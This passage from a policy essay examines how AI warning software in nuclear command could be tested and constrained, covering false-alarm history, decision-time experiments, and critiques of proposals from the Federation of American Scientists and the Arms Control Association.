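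An attacker could exploit a program that can delay a launch by triggering false queries to hold up real retaliation, so each query should expire after a set time and the president should be able to override it. The program should also do its checks while officers are waiting for the radar. A two-minute check that began afterward would use up most of a 2.5-minute decision period.

In practice, no checking program can provide only reassurance. Suppose one casts doubt on 90 percent of false alarms and 5 percent of real attacks. If it casts doubt on the satellite alarm in the earlier example, the chance of attack falls from 9 percent to about 0.6 percent. If it doesn't, the chance rises to about 49 percent. The rule can stop software from taking steps toward a launch, but officers can still treat the absence of a doubt as evidence of an attack. Training should teach them how much this evidence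 raises the chance of attack, or automation bias could make them treat it as proof.

### Testing whether leaders gain time

Developers should test any warning program against the false alarms that have already fooled people or machines. Earlier sections describe at least eight, including those caused by moon echoes in 1960, test data in 1979, a faulty chip in 1980, sunlight in 1983 and a rocket in 1995. The tests should include the computers and message lines around the program, because the 1980 fault was in that equipment and not in the sensors.

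Passing would be a minimum requirement, not proof of safety. Even if the eight alarms were a random sample, a program that handled all of them correctly could still fail on up to 31 percent of future alarms, at 95 percent confidence. The developers would also know the cases in advance and might tune the program to pass. Independent testers should therefore vary the old alarms and invent new ones that the developers haven't seen.

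Testers also need to measure decision time directly. In each exercise, they could record when the leader first had enough information to begin deciding, when staff demanded an answer, and whether a second sensor had reported by then. Comparing exercises with and without the software would show whether the time it saved gave the leader longer to decide.

This would take many exercises. Suppose that decision time has a standard deviation of 3 minutes across exercises, and that the software adds 2 minutes on average. Testers would need about 36 exercises with the software and 36 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5 percent significance level. Presidents won't take part in that many, but former officials could stand in for them. If leaders had less time with the software, the Pentagon should change the procedures or remove the software, however accurate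 it was.

### Proposals to put human control into practice

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a common standard for testing AI before it enters nuclear systems. The Pentagon's nuclear policy officials, Strategic Command and the agency responsible for the warhead stockpile would write the standard together, with help from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would then apply it.

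The framework would test how often a program confidently produces false information, how people use the program, and how well it withstands simulated cyberattacks. Its best feature is that it would test people and software together under realistic conditions, such as when operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. A program that does well alone can still lead a tired officer into a mistake, and few experiments on automation bias have come close to these conditions.

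According to the plan, AI could give leaders more time by processing warning data, but the plan includes no measure of decision time, so its tests wouldn't show whether that happened. Its focus on false information also suits chatbots better than software that classifies radar tracks, because that software can fail by misjudging a real signal. Strategic Command, which wants the technology, would help write and apply the standard. The plan would be stronger if an office outside the command could refuse approval and if the tests had a passing score.

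The plan would also give DARPA and the AI office a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates American nuclear programs between the Pentagon and the Department of Energy. AI specialists would then take part in decisions about new systems early, while designs are still fairly easy to change.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (*Arms Control Today*, November 2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. This is the right aim, since the existing pledges don't explain what an officer or a program must do. But agreements between rivals face the same problems of secrecy and verification as the pledges.

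Kimball suggests the more modest step of having nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on their use of AI in nuclear command and on their safeguards. These reports could be incomplete or false, but they might still reveal differences in what governments mean by human control. A state could explain its rules for separating sensors or approving a launch without publishing its code.

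Some of the most useful safeguards don't depend on a rival's agreement. The United States would be less likely to launch by mistake if it kept its satellite and radar software separate, whether or not Russia did the same. Russia would be safer too, even if it couldn't verify the change. But a country that moves its submarines away from its rival's coast gives the rival more time to judge a warning, and gains time itself only if the rival does the same.
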